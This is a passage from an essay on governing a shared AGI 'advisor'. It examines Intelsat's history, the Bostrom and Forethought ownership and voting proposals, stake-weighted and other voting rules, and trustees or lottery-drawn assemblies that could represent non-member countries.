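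One drawback was that the owners could keep rivals out. According to an estimate cited in the White House paper, the organisation that invested in Intelsat also controlled the local telephone network in 86 per cent of member countries. GAO's *Competition Issues in International Satellite Communications* (1996) reports complaints from satellite companies that some countries licensed ground stations only if they used Intelsat, or charged competitors prohibitive fees. Governments' equal votes were also a weaker check than they seemed. In an estimated 92 per cent of cases, the government had sent its signatory to vote on its behalf, so the investors were largely overseeing themselves.

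Decisions were also slow, since they often needed agreement among many members with different interests. The delays mattered more once fibre-optic cables began to take the busiest telephone routes. Intelsat had to cut its prices to compete, and because it could not charge different customers different rates, it had to cut them for poor countries too. Johnson advised it to stop basing prices on average costs across the world. As Forethought's history explains, rich members gradually lost interest in supporting the system, and the end of the Cold War gave the United States less reason to use satellites to win friends.

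Intelsat became a private company in 2001, after the US Congress had demanded it. *Communication Breakdown?* (Katkin, 2005) describes the alarm this caused in "lifeline" countries, which had no other international carrier. The member states kept a small treaty organisation, ITSO, to make sure the company continued to serve them, but ITSO had no satellites of its own. Katkin nevertheless thought the danger to lifeline countries was remote, because the company had signed contracts to keep serving them at prices no higher than before, and this obligation would survive a bankruptcy.

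ITSO later complained, in its *DG Contribution to ToRs 1 3 and 5* (2025), that Intelsat had refused to use the agreed funding formula and had paid a much lower amount of its own choosing. ITSO's *Coordinator Contribution to ToRs 1 3 and 5* (2026) discusses the need for a new agreement with SES, the company buying Intelsat. ITSO has an obvious interest in arguing for more money, but a watchdog that must negotiate its budget with the company it watches is in a weak position. If A, B and C sold the advisor after ten years, D's hospitals might depend on a similar arrangement, even if the consortium had treated them well until then.

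### Buying votes in an AI company

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under rules set by a host government and that people and governments around the world be able to buy shares. Every share would earn the same profit, but in Bostrom's illustration a class A share has one vote, a class B share ten and a class C share a thousand. Anyone could buy class A shares. Classes B and C might be limited to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and the company might reserve class C for its founders and other key parties. No single foreign country could buy more than a set limit, perhaps 20 per cent.

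This could separate money from power almost completely. If a company had a million shares, with 1,000 in class C and the rest in class A, the class C holders would have 1,000,000 votes against 999,000 and would control the company with 0.1% of its shares. Bostrom stresses that the numbers are only illustrative and would prefer to spread both votes and profits widely, but founders would have good reason to favor the thousand-vote class.

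Bostrom admits that people in poor countries would each have very little influence, but argues that this should be compared with the realistic alternative. If the US government ran the project alone, the 95.8 per cent of humanity who live elsewhere would have no influence. Bostrom compares the two arrangements using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. Share ownership worldwide has a coefficient of roughly 0.90 to 0.92, while an American project would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal say.

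By the same measure, the consortium of A, B and C would score 0.88 if its people counted equally and 0.93 if votes were proportional to payment. Bostrom's model is therefore fairer than an American monopoly but not clearly fairer than a group of states with an eighth of the world's people. We also can't tell from the coefficient who has no votes, and D's farmers probably own few shares.

Bostrom suggests that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people who can't afford them. That might give D's people a voice, but it would have to be paid for, and other shareholders could still outvote them on decisions about their own rainfall. Buying shares is also awkward for anyone who thinks the system is too dangerous to build, because they would have to become part-owners to vote against it. They could avoid giving the company new money by buying from an existing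 investor.

Bostrom's model combines ownership with government regulation. The host government could block a dangerous product, and other governments could regulate what the company sold in their own countries. This would protect D from a faulty medical program but not from the cooling plan.

### Who would win a vote under the January 2026 proposal

Forethought's proposal for an international AGI project draws heavily on Intelsat but gives its largest member more power than the 1971 treaty did. There would be nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would be in proportion to equity, which the proposal divides like this:

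| Holder | Equity | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders, together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing, together | 10% | Unclear |
| Other countries, companies and individuals who buy in | 23% | Countries only |

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. They seem to include prices, and may even include changes to the training limit for members and outsiders, because neither is on the draft treaty's list of major decisions. The other holders have only 48 per cent between them, so they could not pass anything against American opposition.

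Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. They include when to release a model, what limits to put on its instructions, who is in good standing and whether to amend the treaty. The founders together have 67 per cent, a third of a percentage point more than required. Without support from non-founders, the United States would need practically all the other founders' votes, and even one founder with an average holding of just under 2 per cent could block a decision.

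That calculation assumes that all the equity counts towards the total, including shares whose owners can't vote, but the draft doesn't specify whether those shares count. If companies and individuals held 22 of the 23 points for sale and those points were left out, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 78 points. That is exactly two-thirds of the votes, which is enough to make major decisions alone.

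The United States could reach two-thirds sooner, because the project would sell the 23 points in stages. At the start, there might be only 77 points in anybody's hands, and the United States would have 52 of them, or 67.5 per cent. The draft also suggests that the tenth reserved for non-members may carry no votes, since it lists influence over decisions as something members get on top of the benefits for non-members. In that case, the United States would reach two-thirds once companies and individuals held 12 points. The simplest remedy would be to require two-thirds of all equity, including shares that nobody can vote.

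Under another safeguard in Forethought's summary, a major decision would also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five of the other eight. The draft treaty omits this safeguard and requires only two-thirds of the votes. The omission may be an oversight, but it might allow the United States to amend the treaty by itself.

The proposal would also give founding countries two physical safeguards that other countries would not have. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, if this proves technically possible, and its leaders would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. These safeguards might protect Canada better than its votes would.

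### What the reserved tenth is worth to an outsider

The proposal gives countries in good standing 10 per cent of the equity without asking them to invest. Half of this is divided equally between countries and half according to population. If N countries qualify, with P people altogether, a country with p people receives 5/N + 5p/P percentage points. Suppose that 190 countries qualify and have 8,000 million people between them:

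| Country | Equal part | Population part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 million people | 0.026 | 0.875 | 0.901 |
| D, with 200 million | 0.026 | 0.125 | 0.151 |
| 1 million people | 0.026 | 0.001 | 0.027 |

The small country would get about forty times as much equity per person as the largest. None of the three would get a seat on the board of governors, which is for countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment. The largest would pass 1 per cent if enough other countries lost their good standing to bring the qualifying population below about 7,200 million. Even then, its equity might not count, because a gift of shares isn't an investment.

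A country could buy the rest of what it needed. The author expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project raised that much, 1 per cent would cost $10 billion, or about $7 per person in the largest country and $10,000 per person in the smallest.

The reserved tenth is still a real concession by the payers. Since nobody pays for it, the holders of the other 90 points have to cover its cost, and the United States would supply about 58 per cent of the money in return for 52 per cent of the equity. But the founders could take the concession back. Deciding who is in good standing and amending the treaty are both major decisions, and the founders have enough votes for either.

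### Whether feasibility is a good enough reason

The author admits that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but argues that it may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control over AGI, since the likely alternative is one country making all the decisions. Giving the United States a majority reflects its lead in AI and makes it more likely to join. By this reasoning, Canada is better off with a few votes than with none, and so is everyone who would rather Canada had a say.

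If the facts are right, this is a good argument for accepting the proposal over an American monopoly, but it doesn't show that payment creates a right to govern. The founders' places depend on bargaining power as much as money. For example, Forethought's history of Intelsat describes the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC as an irreplaceable part of the supply chain for advanced AI. Yet the 2026 proposal leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, to improve the chances that China will join, and offers it only ordinary membership.

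Feasibility can also change. The United States accepted a 40 per cent cap at Intelsat partly because everyone expected its technological lead to shrink. Forethought's draft is also an interim treaty, which members would have to replace within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But AGI might strengthen the United States' position before then, giving it less reason to give up votes than it had in 1971.

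Payers may not always insist on control. Under the proposal, companies would buy equity without votes, which makes sense only if some investors will put up money for the return alone. Governments may demand more, because a state that helps build a powerful AI will worry about its security as well as its money. But they might still accept less than full control, as Intelsat's members did.

### Contributions and risks that no invoice records

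A country's payment is a poor measure of what it gives up. C pays only 10 per cent of the advisor's cost, but if its people are much poorer than A's, this may take a larger share of their income. The payers can rightly answer that a data centre needs money, however much or little the payers sacrifice to provide it. This explains why the consortium needs A, but not why A's people should have more say than C's about an answer that affects both equally.

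Non-members contribute too. An advisor would learn from text that people all over the world wrote. Workers in D might have checked its early answers, and its chips might contain minerals from D's mines. Even Intelsat needed countries outside its founding group to set aside radio frequencies and allow ground stations on their territory.

The payers usually reply that they have already bought these things. A farmer who sells flour to a bakery doesn't expect a vote on its opening hours. This reply is convincing if D sold its minerals at a fair price, but less so if D was too poor to refuse a bad one. It hardly applies to the writers, most of whom were paid nothing. The payers could offer them money instead of votes, but Forethought's draft lets members contribute services or products instead of money. If a member's computer chips can count as a contribution, it is hard to see why a non-member's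 unpaid writing shouldn't count too.

The most serious difficulty is that people who never invested also bear risks. If the advisor fails, an investor in A loses at most the money A put in. But if it succeeds and the members carry out the cooling plan, a farmer in D could lose their living without ever having had a chance to profit. Anyone who defends the contribution principle because payers bear the risk would, for the same reason, have to give the farmer a say.

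The payers can reply that, like the owners of the waste incinerator, they owe outsiders safety rules or compensation but no control over the advisor. D would still need someone to enforce those duties, and even full ownership has limits. Someone who buys a car can decide who drives it, but has no right to drive it across a neighbour's field. By paying for the advisor, A, B and C may have earned the right to set its budget and choose its staff, but they did not gain a right to control D's rains.

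## Settle what a say is for and how large each share should be

Of the three tests, only the all-affected principle gives D a say in the cooling plan. Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide? Beyond the Democratic Boundary Problem*, thinks the founders should first ask what a say is for, rather than choose the principle they find most convincing and accept whatever follows.

Valentini starts with ordinary cases. Marc should choose which charity gets his money, because the money is his and a forced gift loses its point. A lecturer should set the exam for her own course for a different reason: this arrangement usually produces fair exams. When a university hires somebody, the whole department might vote, or a small committee might choose with help from outside experts. A vote gives more people a sense of having made the choice, but a divided department might never agree. Job candidates have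 the most at stake in a hiring decision, yet nobody thinks they should sit on the committee. No single principle gives the right answer in all three cases.

Valentini thinks of democracy in the same way, as a set of institutions that people can justify by the stability, equality, respect for rights or other goods it achieves in particular circumstances. Valentini, an Italian living in Britain in 2016, could not vote in the referendum on leaving the European Union or in the American presidential election. The American result seemed likely to affect Valentini more, but exclusion from the British vote felt more unfair. Valentini explains this partly by the fact that Britain could easily have let long-term residents vote, while a worldwide election for the American president would be unworkable. EU citizens had also moved to Britain on certain terms, which the referendum threatened to change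 without giving them a say.

Valentini admits that the complaint about changed terms is open to dispute, because every EU country had a right to leave. D's farmers also made plans based on existing conditions, but D's complaint is stronger on this point because A, B and C have no agreed right to change the rains.

This approach gives the founders no formula, and they may disagree about what a say is for. They can still work out which electorate suits each purpose.

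### Four purposes and the electorates they favour

If the purpose of a say is to protect people's interests, D has the strongest claim and E has hardly any. But in Bowman's collection, David Miller points out that a large interest can be a reason to keep someone out. Employees of firms bidding for a government contract may have a lot of money at stake, but they should have no part in awarding the contract, because the decision should be impartial. The members could likewise object that D would be judging its own case. But they gain from the plan, so they are judging their own case too and can't reasonably exclude D on that ground.

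A say can also express people's equal standing. Bengtson and Nielsen (2025) observe in *Having enough of a say* that giving some people two votes and others one easily conveys that those with one are lesser citizens. This purpose favours equal votes for everyone under the same authority, however much each person has to lose. It doesn't require A to let B's people vote in A's elections, because A doesn't govern them. But if the consortium claims to govern the world's climate, equal standing supports a vote for all 8,200 million people, and E's claim is then as good as D's.

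Another possible purpose is to reach good decisions. The usual mathematical argument is Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose a question has a right answer and each voter, independently of the others, has a 60 per cent chance of finding it. The majority in a group of 11 will be right about 75 per cent of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98 per cent. If each voter has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority in the group of 101 will be right about 2 per cent of the time.

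Arrhenius and Markström, also in Bowman's collection, point out that the theorem, read naively, implies that every committee should be as large as possible, which many people would dispute. They think the usual versions leave out what committee members learn between hearing about a question and voting on it. Members can learn more from one another if their backgrounds differ.

The theorem is of limited use to the consortium. Voters who all consult the same advisor will tend to make the same mistakes, so extra voters add little. The cooling plan is also more a conflict of interests than a question with a correct answer. Where the governing body does face a question of that kind, such as which side effects to ask about, this purpose favours a small, varied group with time to study, including a few people who know D's farms.

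The last purpose is to maintain solidarity, or mutual concern, among people who have to live with one another's decisions. Miller argues that solidarity makes people reluctant to impose policies that fellow citizens could not accept, and willing to obey laws they dislike because they expect others to do the same. Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory: why the demos should be bounded by the state*, adds that better-off people will pay for poor people's food or medical care only if they have some concern for them. Without such help, whether people have the time and knowledge to take part in politics depends on their wealth.

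Song concludes that the electorate should normally be the people of a territorial state, where institutions have built up trust and representatives know whom they answer to. Studies of voter turnout offer some support, since turnout is highest in very small countries such as Malta. Mathias Koenig-Archibugi cites other statistical work to argue that size is not much of an obstacle to democracy. Song replies that one index used in this work rates Switzerland as fully democratic from the 1840s, more than a century before Swiss women could vote in national elections. That is a good reason to distrust the index, but it doesn't show that large democracies fail.

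These arguments count against a world electorate, but they also give little support to the consortium's electorate. The people of A, B and C may share nothing except a machine, and they may trust one another no more than they trust the people of D. Song's reasoning mainly supports letting each state govern itself, including D, which can't govern its own farmland if somebody else controls the rain.

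Miller also prefers a stable electorate that decides many things over many years. In a single vote the minority loses, but over a long series each person can expect to be on the winning side more often than not, unless the same majority wins every time. In a permanent world electorate, D's people might get their way on vaccines, prices and batteries and lose only on the cooling plan, but that loss would outweigh the wins if they needed the rain more than all the rest.

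### Whether the consortium is a community

Bauböck (2018), in *Democratic inclusion*, doubts that the principles are rivals, because each covers a different kind of inclusion. People whose interests a decision affects should have those interests represented when legislators make it. People under a government's jurisdiction should have equal protection and a right to contest what the government does. Membership of the community, which normally brings the vote, belongs to those Bauböck calls citizenship stakeholders, people whose freedom and well-being depend on the community governing itself and flourishing. Their claim to membership rests on a lasting stake in the community's future, not on what they would gain or lose from any one decision.

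The consortium hardly looks like a community in this sense. Bauböck has in mind societies that last for generations and in which babies become citizens automatically. The consortium is a voluntary association of states, and nobody is born into it. Bauböck thinks voluntary associations are a bad model for political communities because a club can choose its members freely. The philosopher Christopher Wellman applied that model to states and concluded that they may select immigrants by race, a result Bauböck expects to disturb liberal democrats.

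The members' plan would alter the weather, which few clubs try to do, but the members might still welcome the comparison with a club because clubs don't owe strangers membership. Bauböck also holds that a community's claim to govern itself is legitimate only if other communities can satisfy their own equally good claims at the same time. The cooling plan seems to violate this condition, since D would lose control over something as basic as which crops it can grow. D could object on these grounds even if it didn't want to become a member.

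The consortium might become more of a community if it lasted. After forty years, hospitals and schools everywhere might depend on the advisor, and most people might never have known life without it. According to Bauböck, people usually belong to a state by birth, to a town by living there, and to a union of states by being citizens of a member state. A long-lived consortium would be most like a union of states. D's people could then become members only if D joined, so they would need fair terms of admission more than individual ballots.

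### The cooling plan under five voting rules

Deciding who gets a vote doesn't settle how large each share should be. The following table gives each group's percentage of the votes under five rules. It assumes that everyone votes in their own interest, so D opposes the plan and everyone else supports it. The last rule also assumes that each person in D has 50 times as much at stake as anyone outside D.

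| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By payment | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 | Passes |
| One vote per member | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0 | 0 | Passes |
| By member population | 40 | 10 | 50 | 0 | 0 | Passes |
| One vote per affected person | 4.9 | 1.2 | 6.1 | 2.4 | 85.4 | Passes, 97.6 to 2.4 |
| By stake | 2.2 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 55.6 | 38.9 | Fails, 44.4 to 55.6 |

The choice among the first three rules matters a great deal to the members. If votes follow payment, A can decide everything alone. If each member has one vote, any two can outvote the third. If votes follow population, C can block any proposal but needs one partner to pass anything. D has no votes under any of these rules, so it has no reason to care which one the members adopt.

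Equal votes for everyone affected would still let the plan pass against D, and the members could then say that humanity had approved it. Of the five rules, only votes proportional to stake protect D's harvests.

### Why votes might follow stakes

Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argued in 2010 that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stakes in it. *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) quotes their reply to the objection that this violates equality. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that equal votes express equal respect when people have roughly equal stakes, but seem disrespectful when stakes are very unequal, because people with little to lose can overrule people with a lot to lose.

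Brighouse and Fleurbaey also show mathematically that if people's votes are proportional to their stakes, a majority of votes always selects the option with the greater total well-being. Katharina Berndt Rasmussen explains this result in Bowman's collection. Let g be the units of well-being a person gains from the plan, with a loss counted as negative. The person casts as many votes as the size of g, in favour if g is positive and against if it is negative. The votes in favour minus the votes against then equal the sum of everyone's g, which is the plan's effect on total well-being, so the plan gets a majority exactly when that sum is positive.

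Suppose each person outside D gains one unit of well-being and each person in D loses 50. The plan adds 8 billion units and removes 10 billion, so total well-being falls by 2 billion units and the plan fails.

The proof assumes that there are only two options, because with three or more, some people can do better by voting for something other than their favourite. It also assumes that somebody measures the stakes correctly, in units comparable between a farmer in D and an office worker in A, and that everyone votes for whatever is better for them personally.

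That last assumption makes voting out of sympathy a problem. Suppose each person in D would lose only 30 units, so that the plan would increase total well-being by 2,000 million. The plan would fail if slightly more than one in eight people elsewhere voted against it out of sympathy, because D's losses would count twice, through D's own votes and through those of its sympathisers. Many people would be glad it failed, which suggests that they don't think maximising total well-being is all that matters.

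Self-interested people might also choose stake-weighted votes if they did not know what position they would be in. In 1969 Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor studied a person who must choose a voting rule without knowing which decisions will come up or which side they will be on. Simple majority rule gives that person the best chance of getting their way. But maximizing that chance treats every defeat as equally bad. Berndt Rasmussen shows that a person who cares more about winning when more is at stake would choose votes in proportion to stake. Somebody who did not know where they would be born would have one chance in 41 of being born in D, so the plan's expected value to them would be 40/41 × 1 − 1/41 × 50, a loss of about a quarter of a unit.

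Song objects that proportional votes could give outsiders more say than citizens. For example, an American trade decision might affect the basic interests of many Latin Americans but only minor interests of many Americans. Giving outsiders more say is awkward for a country whose citizens expect to govern themselves. It is easier for the consortium to accept, because D would have a majority on the cooling plan but might have almost no votes on the advisor's budget.

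### How large D's stake must be

The number 50 is invented, and the result depends on it. If each person in D has k times the stake of anyone else, D's share of the votes is 200k / (200k + 8,000). This exceeds one half when k is more than 40. Changes to the rule or to the facts move that point a long way:

| Case | D's people can defeat the plan if k exceeds |
|---|---|
| Everyone votes, simple majority | 40 |
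| The plan needs two-thirds of the votes | 20 |
| E has no vote | 5 |
| Half of D's people lose and the other half gain slightly | 81, for those who lose |

E's people barely care about the plan, but there are so many of them that including them multiplies the stake D needs by eight, so members who had always resisted a world vote might come to favor one. The last row shows how averages can mislead. D's city-dwellers might welcome cooler summers and vote with the rest of the world, and the farmers would then have to outvote everyone else on their own.

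Stake-weighted voting also gives D no protection when its losses fall just short of the level needed to block the plan. If each person in D lost 39 times as much as anyone else gained, the plan would still pass. Angell and Huseby would be uncomfortable with allowing this to maximize the total. They support votes in proportion to stake because people should be authors of their own lives, and they reject sacrificing some people's vital interests to benefit others, except in extreme cases. But the weights alone can't prevent such a sacrifice, so D would also need a right that no majority could override.

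### Other ways to weight votes

Angell and Huseby compare three weighting rules and prefer the one that sets each person's votes separately for each decision, in proportion to how much the decision affects them. Their example has three people and three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to a different person, who supports it, and very little to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, all three proposals lose by two to one, so each person loses the decision they care about most. With votes in proportion to stake, all three pass.

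One worry is that rich people have investments everywhere and so would get votes everywhere. Angell and Huseby reply that investing a lot of money doesn't necessarily give someone a strong interest. A billionaire may have less at stake in a new factory than a few poor families who would lose a place important to their way of life. Angell and Huseby accept that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor ones.

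Brighouse and Fleurbaey's own version goes further by giving a stake more weight if the person is badly off by the standards of social justice. If D's people are poor and the rule doubles their weight, they could defeat the plan with a little over 20 times as much at stake as anyone else, instead of 40. Angell and Huseby object that poor voters might use their extra power to elect someone who makes them poorer. They also object that people disagree about what justice requires, and the rule settles that disagreement before anybody votes.

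The objection about poor voters is not very strong, since no voting rule can guarantee that people vote wisely. The objection about disagreement is better, but it also applies to Angell and Huseby. They answer the worry about billionaires by saying that autonomy matters more for people who have little of it, which means somebody must decide before the vote how much more it matters.

The remaining rule comes from Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, who proposed in 2014 that everyone should have the same total voting power and divide it as they like among the decisions that affect them. They thought giving people more votes for having more interests would violate democratic equality. Under their rule, people with more interests spread the same voting power across more decisions.

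This could save D's harvests without anyone measuring a stake. Suppose each person has 100 points a year. The people of D spend all of theirs on the cooling plan, while everyone else divides theirs evenly among 50 questions, spending two points on this one. D then wins by 20 billion points to 16 billion. D wins whenever people elsewhere spend less than one-fortieth of their points on the plan.

D would then have nothing left for the rest of the year. If the members proposed a second, equally harmful plan, D would have to split its points, and its 10,000 million against each plan would lose to 16,000 million. Whoever controls the agenda could exhaust D's points this way. The consortium could limit the tactic by letting non-members control part of the agenda, or by treating similar proposals as one.

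Angell and Huseby object on grounds of fairness. Goodin and Tanasoca want people to have equal power over the world, and a vote in a powerful country carries more of that power. Suppose Albert votes in France, Brita votes in Sweden, and each falls in love with someone in Australia. Both now have an interest in Australian immigration rules, but on Goodin and Tanasoca's view Albert must have a weaker vote on them because France is more powerful than Sweden. Angell and Huseby think Goodin and Tanasoca equalise voting power for the sake of equality and forget that people want votes to have some control over their own lives.

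### Having enough of a say

Bengtson and Nielsen doubt that equality is the right aim. If nobody had a vote, everyone would have an equal say, but this would be worse than everyone having a vote. They propose instead that each person should have enough of a say. On this view too, the women and black people whom past societies barred from voting had a complaint, since having no vote is not enough.

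This seems to allow unequal votes as long as everybody has a decent minimum, but Bengtson and Nielsen argue that it usually doesn't, because votes are what economists call positional goods, whose value to one person depends on how much of the good others have. A master's degree is worth less in a job market full of people with doctorates. One vote makes you a dictator if nobody else has any, but the least powerful person in the country if everyone else has two.

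Bengtson and Nielsen illustrate the point with two selfish people who vote on how to divide a cake. Once one of them has more than half the votes, the other has no influence, whether they hold 49 per cent of the votes or 1 per cent. They conclude that enough of a say will normally mean an equal say, and so one person, one vote.

Very small inequalities pose a problem for Bengtson and Nielsen's argument. If one random person among five million voters had a second vote, the others would surely still have enough say. Bengtson and Nielsen reply that if an extra vote leaves the others with enough say, the inequality it creates is too small to matter. This is plausible for practical purposes, but an egalitarian could answer that even a harmless second vote needs a justification.

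The cake example is also a problem for equal votes when large groups vote together. With 2.4 per cent of a world electorate, D is in the position of the person with 1 per cent of the cake vote. Bengtson and Nielsen nearly admit this when they discuss a man who is always in the minority and might not have enough influence even with an extra vote. They are writing about individuals in one society, so they don't say what would be enough for a country of 200 million people facing the loss of its rains.

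It might be a separate majority, meaning that the plan would need the support of most voters overall and also of most voters in any country it would seriously harm. Somebody would have to decide whether D's loss was serious, but not whether it was 39 or 41 times as large as anyone else's gain. But D could demand enormous concessions in return for its consent, even for a plan that would save millions of lives in E. Founders who adopted this rule would probably want an exception for emergencies, which would give members a reason to call ordinary plans emergencies.

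### Who measures the stakes

If votes do follow stakes, the consortium can't rely on asking people how much they have at stake, because they can exaggerate without penalty. If everyone claimed the maximum, they would all have equal weight and D would lose again. If only D exaggerated, it could raise its figure from a true 30 to 41 and defeat a plan that would have increased total well-being. People elsewhere could cheat less conspicuously by claiming twice their real gain, which would cut D's figure from 50 to 25 without disputing anything D had said.

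The advisor could forecast the harvests better than anyone, provided that the governing body let D help word the question. But the forecast wouldn't settle how much lost harvests matter. That depends partly on the unit used to measure the loss, and whoever chooses the unit can decide the vote. Suppose the plan costs each person in D $200 a year out of an income of $2,000, and is worth $10 a year to everyone else, who earn $10,000 on average. In dollars, a person in D has 20 times as much at stake as a person elsewhere, and the plan passes. As a share of income, the loss is 10 per cent and the gain is 0.1 per cent, so a person in D has 100 times as much at stake, and the plan fails.

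Even with an agreed unit, if the forecast could be wrong by 30 per cent, D's figure of 50 could be anywhere between 35 and 65. Angell and Huseby concede that an official body might find it very difficult to collect the necessary data, and that doing so might intrude on people's privacy. They treat these as practical problems that don't affect the ideal. These problems are serious for the consortium, because an error of a few points could reverse the result.

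Rules that make people give up influence on one decision to gain it on another reduce the need for an official measurement. Besides Goodin and Tanasoca's fixed total, Berndt Rasmussen mentions storable votes, which people can save for the decisions they care about most, and logrolling, in which people trade support on one question for support on another. D's people would have little reason to exaggerate, because every vote they used on the rains would leave one fewer for vaccines. But these rules help only people who already have votes to save or trade.

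### How often to review the shares, and who should do it

Any formula goes out of date as populations grow, payments change and new answers leave different people worse off. Intelsat's shares changed with each member's use of the system, so the United States didn't have to vote for each cut in its own share. The consortium could let shares based on payment or population adjust automatically too. Shares based on stakes are harder to adjust, because stakes can change completely from one question to the next.

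Song warns against redrawing the electorate for every decision. People would spend most of their political effort arguing about who should have a say rather than what to do. Representatives would not know whom they were acting for, and voters would struggle to learn about the issues in time. For routine matters such as prices and access, this is a good reason to fix the shares for several years at a time. Five years would be reasonable, though the theory doesn't specify a number. A plan to alter the climate is rare and hard to reverse, so its stakes should be assessed separately.

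The governing body shouldn't carry out the review, because its majority would be deciding whether to remain a majority. The political theorist Ian Shapiro points out that courts already decide whose actions harmed whom when they hear injury claims. Song replies that this would be much harder for policies that cross borders, and harder still if the electorate kept changing. A panel could manage a review every five years more easily than a constant stream of claims, especially if non-members appointed half the panel. The members would have to agree to such a panel in the charter, and they are more likely to do so before they know which questions will divide them from everyone else.

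For the same reason, new shares should take effect only after a delay. A government that can't yet tell whether a formula will help or hurt it is roughly in the position of Rae and Taylor's voter, and has a selfish reason to prefer a fair formula. Delay can't help once the cooling plan has been proposed, since everyone already knows who would gain and lose. The panel should therefore choose the unit for measuring stakes at its regular review, before anyone asks the advisor about the weather.

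## Choose people or models to speak for non-members

If A, B and C refuse to give the people of D any votes, D could still be represented in the governing body by a trustee who votes on its behalf, an assembly of ordinary people drawn by lot, or an AI model that predicts what D's people would say. The members would probably accept any of these more readily than a larger electorate. But whoever picks the trustee, runs the lottery or trains the model gains some of the power that D's voters would have had.

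### Trustees who vote for outsiders

Philosophers have discussed trustees mainly for people who can't vote because they don't exist yet. In Bowman's collection, Arrhenius gives each future person a "guardian angel", who votes for whichever option is best for that person. Each angel gets votes in proportion to the person's stake, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey recommend for the living. Arrhenius is describing an ideal, so the angels never misjudge anybody's interests.

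Even perfect angels produce strange results when a decision changes who will exist. Suppose one policy leads to a future population of 1 billion people with excellent lives, each worth 80 units of well-being. Another leads to 100 billion different people whose lives are barely worth living, each worth one unit. The angels of the happy people cast 80 votes each and the other angels cast one each, so the second policy wins by 100 billion votes to 80 billion. Derek Parfit named the view that the second population is better the Repugnant Conclusion. The angels of enough potential people could also outvote everyone now alive. Arrhenius thinks a reader could take this as a reason to reject the scheme, or as a new reason to accept the Repugnant Conclusion.

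The result depends on the assumption that existing can be better for a person than never existing. Without it, the angel of a person who would exist under only one of two policies has no reason to prefer either policy. The choice between large policies changes who meets whom and when they have children, so most people in the distant future would exist under only one of the policies. Hardly any angels would then have a reason to vote, so the living would decide almost everything.

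This puzzle doesn't arise for D's farmers because they already exist, but that also makes it less clear that they need a trustee. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that people should represent themselves whenever possible, and that otherwise the trustee should be whoever is most likely to judge their interests correctly. D's adults could represent themselves now if the members let them. A trustee makes sense for the people who will farm D's land in 2100, but for today's farmers it is a worse option than representing themselves. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also suggest that the electorate as a whole could act as trustee for future people, but Arrhenius objects that they don't explain why it would be suitable. It clearly wouldn't be suitable for D, since the voters of A, B and C gain from the cooling plan.

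The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 created a commissioner whose duties include acting as a guardian of future generations' ability to meet their needs. The commissioner can review what public bodies do and make recommendations, and the bodies must publish a response. But the commissioner has no vote in the Welsh parliament and can't veto anything. Welsh ministers appoint the commissioner and can dismiss one who is unfit or unwilling to do the job, which gives the government some power over one of its critics.

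A trustee for D would need more power than this. Before any vote on the climate, the trustee would ask the advisor how each option would affect D, present the forecast to D's people and vote in their interests. With one vote against three, the trustee would lose. The role would be useful only if it came with votes in proportion to D's stake or a right to block or delay the plan.

The members would then care a lot about who held the office. If they could dismiss the trustee, anyone who blocked a popular plan would risk losing the job. If D's government could do so, the trustee would become its ambassador, which would work well only if the government cared about D's farmers and not mainly about the capital. D's voters could hold the power themselves, but then they might as well elect the trustee. That would give D an elected representative on the governing body, and with it the vote that the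 members had refused.

No such solution exists for the unborn. Their trustee could serve a single fixed term, so that nobody could offer reappointment as a reward, and an outside panel could have the power to dismiss the trustee for neglect, such as voting without having asked for a forecast. The panel shouldn't be able to dismiss a trustee merely for voting the wrong way, because nobody can ask the people of 2100 which way was right. Mistakes are easier to detect when a trustee represents D's living population, because a random survey could show whether people in D agreed with the trustee's votes. Even without a survey, a trustee who sided with the members in every dispute would deserve suspicion.

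### The world assemblies of 2021 and 2026

An assembly drawn by lot doesn't depend on one person's judgement. In 2021 a group of civil-society organisations held the first global one and asked it how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis fairly and effectively. *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) describes how the organisers chose its members. An algorithm picked 100 points on a map, favouring places where more people lived. Near each point, a local organisation found four to six candidates. A second lottery took one person for each point from the pool of 675, so that the final hundred roughly matched the world's population in age, gender, education and opinions about climate change.

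China and India had 18 members each, and the United States had five. About 70 per cent of members earned less than $10 a day, according to the University of Canberra. They met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks, and the hosts arranged interpreters, internet access and payment.

The lottery was less random than planned. The rules called for at least two degrees of separation between hosts and members, but some hosts recruited friends or people they knew from work. Many had little choice, because of pandemic lockdowns or because, as one host in Latin America explained, approaching strangers in the street was dangerous. Recruiting this way gave an advantage to people who already had links with charities and campaign groups. In D, it might favour farmers who had already organised against the plan, or people whom D's government trusted.

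The discussions also covered a narrower range of views than the members held. Forty per cent of members had said that climate change was not a global crisis or that they didn't know, but Curato and colleagues found no climate denial in the group discussions they analysed, little about adapting to a changed climate, and no deep criticism of capitalism. One possible reason is that the expert committee that chose the evidence concentrated on what could be done within five years. Some members thought of the facilitators as teachers and of one another as classmates. An assembly on the cooling plan would be even more vulnerable to this problem, because its main expert would be the advisor, and few farmers would feel able to argue with it.

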